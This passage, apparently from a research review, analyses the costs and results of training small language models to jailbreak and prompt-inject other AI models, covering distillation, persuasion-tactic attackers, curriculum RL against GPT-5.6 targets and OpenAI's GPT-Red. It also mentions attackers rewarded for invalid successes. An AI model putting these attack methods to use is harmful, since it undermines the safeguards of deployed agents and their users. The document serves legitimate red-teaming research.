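| R1's attacks (about 11,000 or 28,800 rewrites) | $113 | $295 |
| Target runs and verdicts for the seed test cases and R1's attacks (20,640 or 38,400) | $146 | $1,440 |
| Target runs and verdicts for the student's attacks in RL (28,200) | $226 | $1,193 |
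| Graphics cards (50 or 500 hours at $2) | $100 | $1,000 |
| Total | $585 | $3,928 |

In both cases, the target and the judges account for about two-thirds of the cost. The main judge is the most expensive part of each check because it costs eight times as much per input token as the agent it judges. R1's output, the expense that distillation is meant to avoid, makes up at most a fifth of the total.

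The table leaves out the cost of using GPT-5 to write the seed test cases, which would add $96 for every cent spent per case. It also covers only one successful training run, whereas Zhou and colleagues trained several versions of the student to compare them.

Labour is a much larger omission. A week of an engineer's time at $100 an hour costs $4,000, more than the total for the high case. A team that already has software for running and judging attacks can avoid some of this work, but a team starting from nothing will probably spend more on people than on computing.

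### When the saving repays the bill

Let *F* be the one-off cost, *c*ₜ and *c*ₛ the costs of the teacher's and the student's tokens per refused case, and *e* the cost of running and judging the attacks. Training pays for itself after

*N* = *F* / [(*c*ₜ + *e*) − (*c*ₛ + *e*)] = *F* / (*c*ₜ − *c*ₛ)

refused test cases. The cost *e* cancels here as long as both attackers need about the same number of attempts, although the same kind of expense makes up most of *F*.

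At DeepInfra's price for R1, the student saves 2.19 cents per refused case. The savings cover the bill after about 27,000 refused cases under the low estimate and 179,000 under the high one, or about 28 and 186 full passes over the 1,920 seed test cases. A team that ran the whole set every night would break even in four weeks under the low estimate or six months under the high one. A team that ran it once before each major release might never break even.

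The savings and the break-even point depend heavily on which model the student replaces. The next table keeps the student's cost at 0.17 cents and assumes that every other model uses as many input and output tokens as R1 with the headings.

| Alternative to the student | Price per million tokens (read / written) | Saving per refused case | Break-even, low case | Break-even, high case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
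| R1, expensive host | $3.00 / $7.00 | 8.56 cents | 10,000 | 55,000 |
| R1, cheap host | $0.50 / $2.15 | 2.19 cents | 27,000 | 179,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, newer version | $0.44 / $1.32 | 1.38 cents | 42,000 | 284,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, older version | $0.14 / $0.28 | 0.20 cents | 295,000 | 1,980,000 |

The highest price is Together AI's, as listed in LLM Reference's *DeepSeek R1 0528 on OpenRouter*. Using this price also raises the cost of collecting R1's examples. The tracker is not fully reliable, since it lists R1 at $0.10 and $0.30 on another host, Novita AI, whose own price list gives $0.70 and $2.50. A tester who could choose between hosts would have little reason to pay Together AI's price anyway.

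The prices in the last two rows come from that list, Novita AI's *Pricing*. V4 Flash is a newer and cheaper model from the company that made R1. Nobody has published a comparison of V4 Flash and the student as attackers, so the two rows show only how prices affect the result. If a cheap general model attacks as well as R1 did, the financial case for training a small one is very weak, because the tester could add the four headings to the cheap model's instructions instead.

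Price changes can also favour the student. In August 2026, DeepSeek raised its own price for V4 Flash from $0.28 per million output tokens to $1.32 at peak hours and $0.66 at other times, according to Fortune's *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (2026). Such increases don't affect a tester who owns a trained student and a card to run it on. Changes in the student's own price matter much less. Maxim AI's *qwen3-8b* page later listed the student's base model at $0.12 per million input tokens and $0.45 per million output tokens, which would raise the cost per case only from 0.17 to 0.23 cents.

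Skipping RL would more than halve the cost, to about $260 or $1,740. If the student's outputs were about as long without RL, it would then pay for itself after roughly 12,000 or 79,000 refused cases, respectively. SFT produced most of the student's improvement, so a tester with a small budget could reasonably skip RL.

### Cost per valid success

A cheap attack has little value if it fails or no longer tests the intended risk. A better measure is the cost of each valid success, meaning an attack that really caused the unsafe behaviour and stayed faithful to its seed test case. If *c* is the full cost of attacking a refused case, *A* the success rate among refusals, and *v* the share of recorded successes that are valid, then

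cost per valid success = *c* / (*A* × *v*).

On GPT-5-mini, *A* is almost the same for the two attackers, at 49.7 per cent for the student and 50.3 per cent for R1 with the headings. In the low case, a recorded success costs 3.6 cents with the student and 7.9 cents with R1. In the high case, it costs 17.7 cents with the student and 21.8 cents with R1. These costs include the target and the main judge, but not the initial run of each seed test case.

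Dividing the cost per success by *v*, the share of successes that are valid, gives the cost per valid success, but neither attacker's *v* is published. If the two shares are equal, the student stays cheaper by the same proportion. There is some reason to expect the student's share to be lower, because its RL reward ranked an invalid success above an honest failure. In the low case, the student would lose its advantage only if its valid share were less than 45 per cent of R1's. In the high case, the threshold is 81 per cent, so if 90 per cent of R1's successes were valid, at least 73 per cent of the student's would have to be.

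The thresholds become much stricter when people check the results. Suppose a reviewer spends two minutes on each recorded success, at $30 an hour. This adds a dollar to each one, and the formula becomes

cost per valid success = (*c* / *A* + *h*) / *v*,

where *h* is the cost of the review. In the low case, the student's cost before dividing by *v* is now $1.04 and R1's is $1.08. The student would lose its whole advantage if its valid share were 86 per cent and R1's were 90. With human review, a tester gains far more from an attacker whose successes are real than from one whose tokens are cheap. Measuring *v* on a sample of a few hundred successes from each attacker would therefore be worth more than further savings on tokens.

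### Reusing the student, or training it again

The student pays for itself only if it remains useful long enough to break even. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5-mini, the only model the student practised against, on 11 December 2026, along with GPT-5. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gave 23 October as the shutdown date for o4-mini, the third target in the study. The version of GPT-5-mini being shut down dates from August 2025, so an attacker that worked only on it would have had at most 70 weeks of use. At one full pass a week, that is enough to repay the low bill but not the high one.

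If the student also works on other targets, the developer saves more with each one without paying for distillation again. A developer who tested five targets a week would recover the low distillation cost in less than six weeks and the high one in about 37. The savings therefore depend partly on how well small attackers transfer to new targets.

If a student stops working on new targets, the tester could reuse R1's examples and repeat only the RL stage against the new model. At the same prices, this would cost about $320 or $2,190, and the student would need another 15,000 or 100,000 refused cases, respectively, to recover the cost. Few testing programmes will have that many cases for every new model. Retraining for every target would be even harder to justify by savings on tokens for an attacker trained on the scale of GPT-Red.

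The price of judging is likely to fall, however. OpenAI will also retire GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini on 14 January 2027, and recommends replacing both with GPT-6 Luna. CostBench's *OpenAI API Usage Pricing* lists Luna at $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written, as of October 2026. Luna would lower the full training bill from $585 to about $340 in the low case and from $3,928 to about $2,310 in the high case, if it produced no more tokens than the old judges. The tester would first have to check Luna's verdicts against human labels, because Zhou and colleagues measured the 94 per cent agreement only for GPT-4.1.

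## What else can a small attacker be taught from?

In the SIRAJ student's training data, a short diagnosis and plan come before every attack. Other teams have trained students on finished attacks alone, or on the probabilities behind a teacher's output. Some students learned to reason in a set format without a preferred tactic, and others learned from explanations that a model added after the attack was written. Most of the targets in these studies date from 2023 and 2024, so the success rates are out of date.

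### Training without any reasoning

*KDA* (Liang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) trains its attacker only on successful prompts, with three attack methods as the teacher instead of one large model. AutoDAN mutates existing prompts and selects among the results. PAIR is the black-box loop that Chao and colleagues introduced. GPTFuzzer uses OpenAI models to rewrite and recombine about 80 human-written prompts.

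Each of the three methods supplied 50 prompts that had worked against each of four targets, for a total of 600, and GPT-4o blended pairs of prompts into 200 more. Each example contains a harmful request, a label for the style of attack and the finished prompt. The student, Vicuna-13B, learned by SFT to write the prompt from the request and the label, so a tester can ask it for a particular style. In Liang and colleagues' tests, PAIR also ran on Vicuna-13B, so the student probably learned that style from the results of a search rather than from a larger model's skill.

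With 30 attempts at each of 50 requests, the student succeeded on 84 per cent of requests against Llama-2-7B, compared with 38 per cent for GPTFuzzer, 22 per cent for PAIR and 16 per cent for AutoDAN. Against GPT-4 Turbo, the student succeeded on 88 per cent and GPTFuzzer on 78 per cent, a difference within sampling error for 50 requests. PAIR was at a disadvantage because it works by revising prompts, and the researchers split its 30 attempts into 15 separate conversations of two, so it could revise each prompt only once.

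Liang and colleagues credit much of the student's success to its mix of styles. The table shows the student's success rates, in per cent, on 200 requests from HarmBench, a public test set with its own judge model. The student had 30 attempts at each request. For the results in the last column, it chose styles based on what had worked so far.

| Target | AutoDAN style | PAIR style | GPTFuzzer style | Blended style | Equal mix | Chosen by results |
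|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 78.0 | 29.0 | 61.3 | 63.3 | 62.5 | 77.5 |
| Llama-2-13B | 69.5 | 34.0 | 44.5 | 60.0 | 59.5 | 69.5 |
| Vicuna-7B | 86.0 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 94.0 | 99.0 | 98.5 |
| Qwen-14B | 87.0 | 64.0 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 98.5 | 100.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 68.5 | 24.0 | 19.6 | 40.2 | 56.5 | 68.5 |

No style is best everywhere, so a tester who knows nothing about the target is safer trying several. But in every row of the table, the best single style does at least as well as the equal mix. Choosing by results works mainly because it finds that style and keeps using it. The equal mix beat every single style on only two of the ten targets. It led by half a point on Vicuna-13B, and by 31.5 per cent to 27.5 per cent on GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers tested with ten attempts. The experiment is weak evidence about mixed training data, because the same student produced all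 the styles. A student trained on AutoDAN's prompts alone might have done just as well on Llama-2.

The best-known results come from a longer run with an equal mix and up to 120 attempts. The student succeeded on 88.5 per cent of requests against Llama-2-7B, one of the four targets that had supplied its training prompts. Against models left out of training, it reached 83.5 per cent on Llama-2-13B and 100 per cent on Vicuna-13B, Mistral-7B and two Qwen models, but only 4.5 per cent on Claude 2.1.

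Most of these models left out of training were easy targets. Llama-2-13B and Vicuna-13B are larger versions of models used in training, and older methods succeeded on more than 79 per cent of requests against each of the four models where the student scored 100. Claude 2.1 was the hard one, with no older method exceeding 2.5 per cent. The student scored 4.5 per cent on it, which is nine requests out of 200. With 120 attempts at each request, a judge that wrongly approved one failed reply in about 2,600 would produce the same figure even if no attack had succeeded.

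The comparison with those older methods is also weak. Liang and colleagues took the older methods' scores from HarmBench and note that the settings behind them are undisclosed, so nobody can tell how many attempts each method had. The student scored 88.5 per cent on Llama-2-7B, far above the best older score of 34.5, but its 120 attempts may explain part of the gap. On GPT-4 Turbo, a variant of TAP, a tree-search method, scored 81.9 per cent, compared with the student's 64.0.

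A finished prompt contains only the words the teacher produced, not the alternatives to which it also gave a high probability. *Efficient and Stealthy Jailbreak Attacks via Adversarial Prompt Distillation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the original form of distillation, in which the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities. The teacher is a Llama model, and the student is BERT, an older model with about 110 million parameters, built to fill in missing words rather than write text from start to finish. The student rewrites existing jailbreak prompts, which the researchers supply as templates.

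Training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ *P*(*i*) log[*P*(*i*)/*Q*(*i*)], where *P*(*i*) and *Q*(*i*) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to option *i*. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. A setting called temperature flattens both sets early in training, so that the student learns about the less likely options, and sharpens them later. The student's success rate on GPT-4 was 63.0 per cent with this changing temperature and 33.4 per cent with a fixed one.

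Because the two models divide text into different tokens, the researchers added layers that translate both outputs into a shared form. Training adjusts the layers on both sides, so the divergence can also fall if the layers discard whatever the two models disagree about. A low divergence therefore does not prove that the student has learned the teacher's choice of words.

Li, Zhang and colleagues report a 96.4 per cent success rate on GPT-4, using requests from AdvBench, another public test set. For that figure, they counted every reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. When GPT-4o judged whether the replies were harmful, the rate was 69.2 per cent. The two measures agreed to within a point on the other three main targets, so the choice of judge mattered most on the best-defended model. The student's failed prompts may partly explain the gap. Two published examples are mostly strings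 of unrelated words, and a confused reply to such a prompt is neither a refusal nor harmful.

On HarmBench, with GPT-4o as judge, the student beat its teacher on all four targets, including by 63.0 per cent to 54.5 on GPT-4 and by 86.2 to 85.7 on Vicuna-7B. But only the student had a final stage of RL. Without it, the student scored 57.1 per cent on GPT-4 and 83.3 on Vicuna-7B, the latter below the teacher's score. The remaining lead of 2.6 points on GPT-4 would be less than one standard error even if the test used all of HarmBench's roughly 400 requests, so the result can't show that distillation produced a student better than its teacher. Templates picked at random and used unchanged succeeded only 23.7 per cent of the time, which does show that a tiny model can improve on the templates it starts from.

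The researchers also trained BERT by SFT on the teacher's prompts, and it succeeded on 1.9 per cent of requests against GPT-4. They take this as evidence for matching probabilities instead. But 1.9 per cent is far worse than using the templates unchanged, so SFT must have damaged prompts that already worked, probably because BERT is poorly suited to writing text. Vicuna-13B and Qwen3-8B, which are designed to write text, both learned to attack by SFT.

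Li, Zhang and colleagues describe the student as 3.7 times faster and 11.3 times smaller than its teacher, but they calculated those ratios against a 1-billion-parameter Llama, while the success rates come from an 8-billion-parameter one. Compared with the larger model, the student is 73 times smaller and only about twice as fast. The reported memory use of 11.68 megabytes is too low for BERT, whose parameters would need over 100 megabytes even at one byte each. The researchers also report 11.68 million as the parameter count of ALBERT, a smaller model they tried as a student.

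### A reasoning format without a preferred tactic

Liang and colleagues, like Zhou and colleagues, kept only successful attacks. In *PsychJail*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) deliberately did not filter for success. They argue that a student trained only on successes inherits a preference for whatever worked against the teacher's targets, and that discovering what works should be left to RL.

Their attacker holds a conversation of up to five turns. At each turn it writes an analysis of the target's last reply, names one of 40 persuasion tactics from social psychology, and then writes a message, which is the only part the target sees. The analysis covers whether the target has recognised the previous message as an attempt at persuasion, in which case the same tactic should work less well. This reasoning is structured like SIRAJ's but has fewer headings.

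A 405-billion-parameter model wrote 5,686 demonstration conversations to train Qwen2.5-3B, a student 135 times smaller. Feng and colleagues checked that each turn followed the format and named a tactic from the list, but not whether the attack worked. Not selecting for success removes one source of bias, but the teacher still chose the tactics, so its own biases remain in the data. They argue against training only on successful conversations, but they did not train a student that way, so their argument is untested.

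GRPO then rewards the attacker for getting harmful replies, and rewards it more for getting them earlier, provided that every turn follows the format. The format check only tests whether the analysis is present, so an attacker could write a useless one at each turn and still earn the full reward.

The trained attackers averaged 87.3 per cent over four targets and three test sets. TROJail, an earlier method that also applies RL to whole conversations but has no list of tactics, averaged 86.2 per cent, a difference of less than one standard error. The 87.3 per cent is an average across four attackers, each tested on the model it had trained against. The best single attacker averaged 83.6 per cent over the same tests. Feng and colleagues don't compare the student with its teacher, so we can't tell from the study how much of the teacher's skill the student learned.

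They removed parts of the method one at a time and tested each version against Qwen2.5-7B:

| Version | Mean success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Full method | 93.0 |
| No extra reward for early success | 90.4 |
| Success counts even if a turn breaks the format | 87.7 |
| No separate reward for format | 84.4 |
| No demonstrations before RL | 66.5 |

The demonstrations matter most, but partly because they teach the format. A badly formatted turn ends the conversation at once, so a student that doesn't know the format wastes most of its early practice. Even so, RL without a teacher's examples reached 66.5 per cent. The researchers attribute the 5.3 points lost in the third row to the link between analysis and success. But the rule checks only format, and no version leaves out the analysis itself, so the loss could equally come from less orderly output.

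The analysis seems to have had limited scope to help, because between 63 and 71 per cent of all requests succeeded on the attacker's first message, before there was any reply to analyse. It could matter more for the requests that failed on the first message. By the third message, the attacker had succeeded on 38 per cent of these against Llama-3.1-8B and 82 per cent against Mistral-7B.

RL also narrowed the attacker's choice of tactics, even though it started without a preferred one. The attacker used 27 of the 40 tactics, but storytelling and logical argument accounted for most of its successes. The entropy of its successful tactics was only as high as that of an even split between two tactics on Gemma-2-9B, and between three and four on Mistral-7B.

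Feng and colleagues provide better evidence than SIRAJ on whether the attacker's messages used the tactics it named. Two judge models agreed that they did in 85.7 per cent of turns after RL, up from 78.3 per cent in the teacher's demonstrations. On opening messages the share rose from 52.6 to 83.9 per cent. Human labels on 300 turns broadly supported the judges. The named tactic is therefore a fairly reliable record of what the attacker did. This is useful to a tester who wants to know why a target failed, even if naming the tactic didn't make the attack stronger.

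### Explanations written after the attack

Demonstrations like these need a model that can reason and attack at the same time. Many known attacks have no recorded reasoning. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) added the reasoning afterwards in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*. They built an attacker to supply material for training agents to resist prompt injection.

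One method started with six simple families of attack, which hijacked an undefended agent in roughly 6 to 17 per cent of cases, and applied them to new malicious tasks. The undefended target model, Qwen3-4B or Llama-3.1-8B, then wrote a short account of how each attack had turned the task into the finished injection. The attacker learned by SFT to produce the account followed by the injection, and was then trained with RL. The method needs no large teacher, so it is cheap and works with any collection of attacks, including ones that people wrote.

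A small attacker can learn less from such an account than from R1's four-part summary. The account describes how the attack was put together, whereas R1 also had to work out why a particular agent had refused an earlier version. Like other reasoning written in reverse, the account may also justify the attack instead of leading to it. RL does little to correct this, because it gives a small reward for the account's format and none for its accuracy. The main rewards are for hijacking the agent and for using strategies that earlier attacks don't cover.

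He and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning only on the defending agent, and don't report an attacker trained without the explanations. Training the defending agent to check each action against the user's task cut the success rate of unfamiliar fixed attacks from 19.6 to 4.19 per cent. This result is uncertain, because another table lists the same attack success rate and the same rate of completed user tasks for a version without that reasoning. Checking an action against a known task is also a different job from inventing an attack, so the benefit may not carry over to attackers.

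### Which designs isolate the value of reasoning?

None of these four designs isolates the effect of written reasoning. The student models of Liang and colleagues and of Li, Zhang and colleagues succeed against older chatbots without it, but neither study includes a version with reasoning for comparison. Feng and colleagues and He and colleagues include reasoning in every version of their attackers, so its effect can't be separated from that of the demonstrations and RL.

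The studies' scores aren't directly comparable because their attackers had anything from five messages to 120 attempts. The best control is therefore still Zhou and colleagues' student model trained only on answers.

The missing experiments would be fairly simple. Feng and colleagues could delete the analysis from their demonstrations, relax the format check to match, and repeat the RL. The most informative measure would be success on requests where the first message failed, because the attacker then has a failed attempt to diagnose. He and colleagues could delete the explanations from their warm start and keep the same injections. If the attackers did equally well without the deleted text, the examples and the practice would account for their success, and a tester could save the cost of the extra text.

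## Can a small attacker break a much stronger target?

A small attacker working from instructions alone usually fails against a much stronger target. With the right training it can succeed, at least at prompt injection. In the clearest test so far, a 4-billion-parameter model had no success against two of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models before training. After training, it succeeded within ten attempts on 93.8 per cent of the test cases against one and 45.0 per cent against the other. The hard part is the cold start, when the attacker has no successful attacks to learn from. This problem did not arise in SIRAJ, because its untrained student could already turn about a quarter of GPT-5's refusals into unsafe behaviour.

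### Prompted attackers fall behind

The main evidence against small attackers comes from Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. They tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs, using 22 open models as attackers and 29 models as targets. Each attacker tried several published prompting methods, including the black-box loop of Chao and colleagues, on 50 requests from HarmBench. It had up to 25 attempts at each request, and the researchers kept the result of its best method. They first removed the attackers' safety training so that a refusal to write attacks would not look like a lack of skill.

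The measure of general capability was MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from physics to law. An attacker's average success rate rose almost linearly with its MMLU-Pro score. Against any one target, the success rate followed an S-shaped curve, staying high while the attacker was more capable than the target and dropping quickly once it was less capable.

The researchers measure the distance between the two models on a logit scale, where logit(*p*) = log[*p* / (1 − *p*)]. If the attacker scores *a* on MMLU-Pro and the target scores *t*, the capability gap is

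*δ* = logit(*a*) − logit(*t*).

The logit stretches out differences near the top of the scale, where each further point is harder to gain. A step from 90 to 95 per cent counts about as much as one from 45 to 63. The predicted success rate then comes from a straight line on the same scale:

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × *δ* − 0.79,

where the two numbers describe the median trend across the targets.

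If Qwen2.5-7B, which scores 0.46, attacks Qwen2.5-72B, which scores 0.63, the logits of their scores are −0.16 and 0.53, a gap of −0.69. The line gives a logit of 1.73 × (−0.69) − 0.79 = −1.99, or a success rate of 12 per cent. The table adds three other cases, the last with a hypothetical target that scores 0.90.

| Attacker (score) | Target (score) | Gap | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
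| Qwen2.5-72B (0.62) | Qwen2.5-7B (0.45) | +0.69 | 60% |
| Any model | Equally capable model | 0 | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (0.46) | Qwen2.5-72B (0.63) | −0.69 | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (0.46) | Imaginary target (0.90) | −2.36 | 0.8% |

On this evidence, a tester with a 7-billion-parameter attacker could expect almost nothing from a frontier target, even with 25 attempts at each request.

The line is only a rough guide to any particular pair. Four early Llama models were much harder to break than their scores predicted, probably because of heavier safety training. For gaps beyond −3.5, the line predicts success rates of 0.1 per cent or less, but Panfilov and colleagues report only that the rates they measured there did not exceed 20 per cent. Better attack methods also raised the curve and let attackers succeed across wider gaps.

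More importantly for small attackers, the study covers only prompted models. It uses the MMLU-Pro score as a stand-in for attacking skill, but specialised training can improve that skill without raising the score. The researchers accept that their curve may miss a weak model that training has turned into a strong attacker. They doubt that such models would stay very useful, because earlier trained attackers often transferred poorly to newer targets.

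In the same study, attack success correlated more strongly with scores in psychology and other social sciences than with scores in science and mathematics. If this means that attacking depends mostly on a narrow skill such as persuasion, a small model might learn that skill through training without catching up to its target in everything else.

### Why an attacker that always fails cannot learn

If success is all that earns a reward, GRPO can learn only from a group of attempts that includes both successes and failures. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, call such a group informative. If each of *K* attempts succeeds with probability *s*, the chance of an informative group is

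1 − (1 − *s*)ᴷ − *s*ᴷ.

Here (1 − *s*)ᴷ is the chance that every attempt fails, and *s*ᴷ is the chance that every attempt succeeds. For groups of ten, the formula gives:

| Chance of success per attempt | All ten fail | All ten succeed | Informative groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99.0% | almost never | 1.0% |
| 0.05 | 59.9% | almost never | 40.1% |
| 0.2 | 10.7% | almost never | 89.3% |

An attacker that succeeds once in a thousand attempts therefore learns nothing from 99 of every 100 groups. In a run of 2,800 groups, or 28,000 attacks, it would learn from about 28 groups, compared with more than 1,100 if it succeeded once in twenty attempts. Occasional success is enough for rapid progress, but progress slows severely below that level. The formula is symmetric, so the attacker learns as little from a target it breaks 99.9 per cent of the time as from one it breaks 0.1 per cent of the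 time.

These figures assume that every test case is equally difficult. An average success rate of 5 per cent could also mean that the attacker always succeeds on one case in twenty and never on the rest, and then no group would be informative. The full formula therefore averages over the separate chances for each case.

Researchers had already developed ways to train an attacker when few of its attacks succeed. PISmith, which Yin and colleagues published earlier in 2026, encourages the attacker to vary its output when successes are rare and gives extra weight to the attacks that work. RL-Hammer, which Wen and colleagues published in 2025, trains the attacker on an easy target and a hard one together, so that some attacks succeed from the start. Both methods helped against GPT-5-nano, a moderately difficult target. On InjecAgent, a set of simulated agent tasks, a single PISmith attack succeeded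 95 per cent of the time and a single RL-Hammer attack 86 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for plain GRPO.

Neither method can do much when no attack succeeds. Giving extra weight to successes then has no effect. Varying the output may eventually produce a success, but each attempt requires running the target, and training already needs many attempts. *Heads of Security* (2026), for example, trained each 8-billion-parameter RL-Hammer attacker for 1,240 steps of 80 attacks, or about 99,000 attacks.

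### A 4-billion-parameter attacker against GPT-5.6

Yin and colleagues solved the problem by training the attacker against a curriculum of increasingly robust models, while keeping the attacker, the test cases and the training method the same. The attacker was Qwen3-4B, trained with PISmith, and the hardest targets were GPT-5.6-Luna and the more robust GPT-5.6-Terra.

The test was AgentDyn, a set of 560 prompt-injection cases in which an agent handles shopping, daily errands or work on GitHub. The table gives success rates in per cent for a single attempt and for ten independent attempts.

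| Training | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-5.6-Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Directly on the final target, with PISmith | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| On an easy target and the final target together, with RL-Hammer | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| On a very weak target, then the final target | 0.4 / 1.4 | not tested |
| On a somewhat stronger target, then the final target | 66.3 / 87.5 | 0.9 / 1.6 |
| On the full series, ending with Terra | 69.6 / 93.8 | 18.3 / 45.0 |

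The attacker's success depended almost entirely on which easier targets it practised on first. An attacker that had practised on a very weak model did well against that model but learned to contradict the user's instructions openly, which robust models are trained to reject. Practice on a somewhat stronger model produced less confrontational attacks, which had some initial success against Luna. To make progress against Terra, the attacker also had to practise on Luna first.

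Before the Terra stage, the researchers checked for this foothold by running two frozen attackers ten times on each of the 180 GitHub cases. The attacker that had not trained on Luna failed in all 1,800 attempts. The one that had succeeded in 1.9 per cent of attempts, with successes in 6.1 per cent of the cases.

Those two percentages correspond to about 34 successes on 11 cases. If every case had been equally easy, the same number of successes would have been spread over about 17 per cent of them. Because the successes fell on so few cases, at least 94 per cent of groups at the start of the stage would have given the attacker nothing to learn from, yet training still raised its ten-attempt success rate on the GitHub cases from 6.1 to 58.3 per cent.

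The other attacker had no successes in 1,800 attempts, but its true average success rate could still be as high as about 0.17 per cent. It might eventually have succeeded with many more attempts, but getting a success against the easier targets took fewer.

The overall scores slightly overstate the attacker's strength because they include the GitHub cases it trained on. The published rates for the three domains are consistent with 180 GitHub cases, 200 daily-errand cases and 180 shopping cases. With those counts, leaving out GitHub lowers the ten-attempt rate from 93.8 to 92.6 per cent on Luna and from 45.0 to 38.7 per cent on Terra. The study also reports only one result for each series of targets, with no spread across repeated training runs, so small differences between the rows could be due to chance, but the gap between 1.6 and 45.0 per cent is far too large for that.

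This result broadly fits the capability-gap study. Without training, the same 4-billion-parameter model scored zero against both targets, much as the curve for prompted attackers would suggest. Training then raised its score far above the curve, a kind of gain that Panfilov and colleagues had said their measure might miss. However, one study covers jailbreaks and the other prompt injection.

### Targets the attacker had never seen

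An attacker that worked only on Terra would have little value after Terra was replaced. The researchers therefore tested the final attacker on six models that were not used in its training. The last column of the table excludes the GitHub cases and is calculated from the published rates for the other two domains.

| Target | One attempt (%) | Ten attempts (%) | Ten attempts without GitHub (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
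| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 71.4 | 95.4 | 95.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B with the SecOPD defence | 49.0 | 87.1 | 90.5 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 21.4 | 47.3 | 31.8 |
| Muse-Spark-1.2 | 14.2 | 35.5 | 30.5 |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 7.7 | 22.3 | 12.1 |
| Gemini-3.6-flash | 6.6 | 21.8 | 20.0 |

Before training, the attacker scored zero on five of these models and 0.2 per cent on Muse-Spark-1.2. The results therefore show that trained attackers can be useful against models other than the one they practised on, contrary to expectation. The success against SecOPD is particularly striking because its developers designed it to resist attackers that adapt.

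On some targets, though, much of the success came from the familiar domain. Against GPT-6-Luna, the attacker broke 80.0 per cent of the GitHub cases but only 15.0 per cent of the shopping cases. A tester who looked only at the overall rate could badly overestimate how well the attacker would do against a new kind of agent.

The attacker also worked on AgentDojo, which has 629 cases in four other settings. Against Terra, it succeeded on 29.9 per cent of them within ten attempts. Its success rate against Terra varied widely by setting, with 91.4 per cent for agents using the messaging service Slack and 17.7 per cent for agents doing office work. An earlier version that had stopped training at Luna succeeded on 72.5 per cent of the cases against Luna.

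The attacker's ten-attempt success rate on AgentDyn fell only slightly, from 48.4 to 43.6 per cent, when the target, Terra, used high rather than low reasoning effort. The SIRAJ agents all ran at their lowest reasoning effort, and the Terra result is mild evidence that this setting may not have inflated their failure rates by much, although they faced a different kind of attack.

A transferred attacker can also serve as the starting point for more training. A further stage of training on Muse-Spark-1.2 raised the attacker's ten-attempt success rate on that model from 35.5 to 82.3 per cent. Its rate on the next version, Muse-Spark-1.3, also rose, from 22.0 to 73.9 per cent, without any training on that version, which Meta had reported was better at resisting prompt injection. Testers therefore need not repeat the expensive early stages of training for every release.

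The attacker's weakest result was against GPT-5.6-Sol, the most robust model in its family. It succeeded in 2.9 per cent of attempts, and within ten attempts on 7.3 per cent of cases. This is slightly better than its predecessor's initial result against Terra, so another stage of training might work, but the researchers could not afford to run it.

### GPT-Red, the large alternative

OpenAI took the opposite approach with GPT-Red, training a frontier model, GPT-5.5, at production scale. Starting from such a strong model largely avoids the cold start. In a test against GPT-5.1, GPT-5.5 roughly matched human testers with a single attack and no special training.

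Wallace and colleagues trained the attacker and a group of defending models at the same time. The attacker earned a reward for a valid attack, and the defenders earned one for resisting it and finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, the attacker had to find new methods. This also works as a curriculum, but the difficulty rises without anyone having to choose the next target.

GPT-Red can try an attack on the target, read the result and revise the attack. It succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of test scenarios, compared with 13 per cent for people, according to OpenAI's July 2026 announcement of GPT-Red. The scenarios came from a public competition and differed from those in its training. The comparison did not match the effort of the two sides, and the researchers caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

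The comparison with untrained GPT-5.5 is a better test of the effect of training, because both models could use the same tools. GPT-5.5 improved considerably when it could test its attacks, but GPT-Red still did better with the same number of tests. On ten other tasks that involved stealing data from a coding agent, the two made similar progress at first, but GPT-5.5 then stalled on the harder tasks while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red also manipulated a real vending-machine agent in OpenAI's office, cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancelling another customer's order.

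One finding from GPT-Red's development raises a doubt about the small attacker. The attacker often settled on a narrow set of strategies when trained against a single defender, but learned to look for each defender's particular weakness when trained against many. In an experiment with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on others, which suggests that the attacker was adapting to its target.

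The small attacker faced one target at a time, so it may have narrowed in the same way. Its success on six new models doesn't rule this out, because one widely effective strategy could produce the same rates. The curriculum study measures how often attacks succeed but not how much they vary. A narrow attacker could still reveal a serious fault, but it would be of little help in finding the faults that remain after a developer fixes that one. Such fixes can work. One kind of attack that an early GPT-Red discovered succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10 per cent on GPT-5.6 Sol.

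OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and GPT-Red's success rate against the new model was below 4 per cent. For direct prompt injections, the rate on GPT-5.6 Sol was 0.05 per cent. These figures don't show that a 4-billion-parameter model is a better attacker than GPT-Red, because the two faced different conditions. GPT-Red had trained on models only up to GPT-5.5 and was tested on a model already trained on its attacks, whereas the small attacker trained directly on its targets, Luna and Terra. The tests and the numbers of attempts also differed.

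Sol is the closest to a neutral target, since the small attacker never trained on it. The small attacker succeeded there in 2.9 per cent of attempts, about as low as GPT-Red's rate. Its results do show, however, that one strong attacker's low success rate does not prove a target is robust in general. If Luna and Terra received the same kind of training as the rest of their family, that training left weaknesses that a far smaller model could learn to find.

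### Could distilled reasoning replace the easier targets?

Choosing a series of easier targets takes time, and each target requires a full stage of RL. A teacher's examples might give a small attacker its first successes with less time and training. Nobody appears to have published a test of this with distilled reasoning on a target that the untrained attacker never breaks, and the available evidence comes from easier problems.

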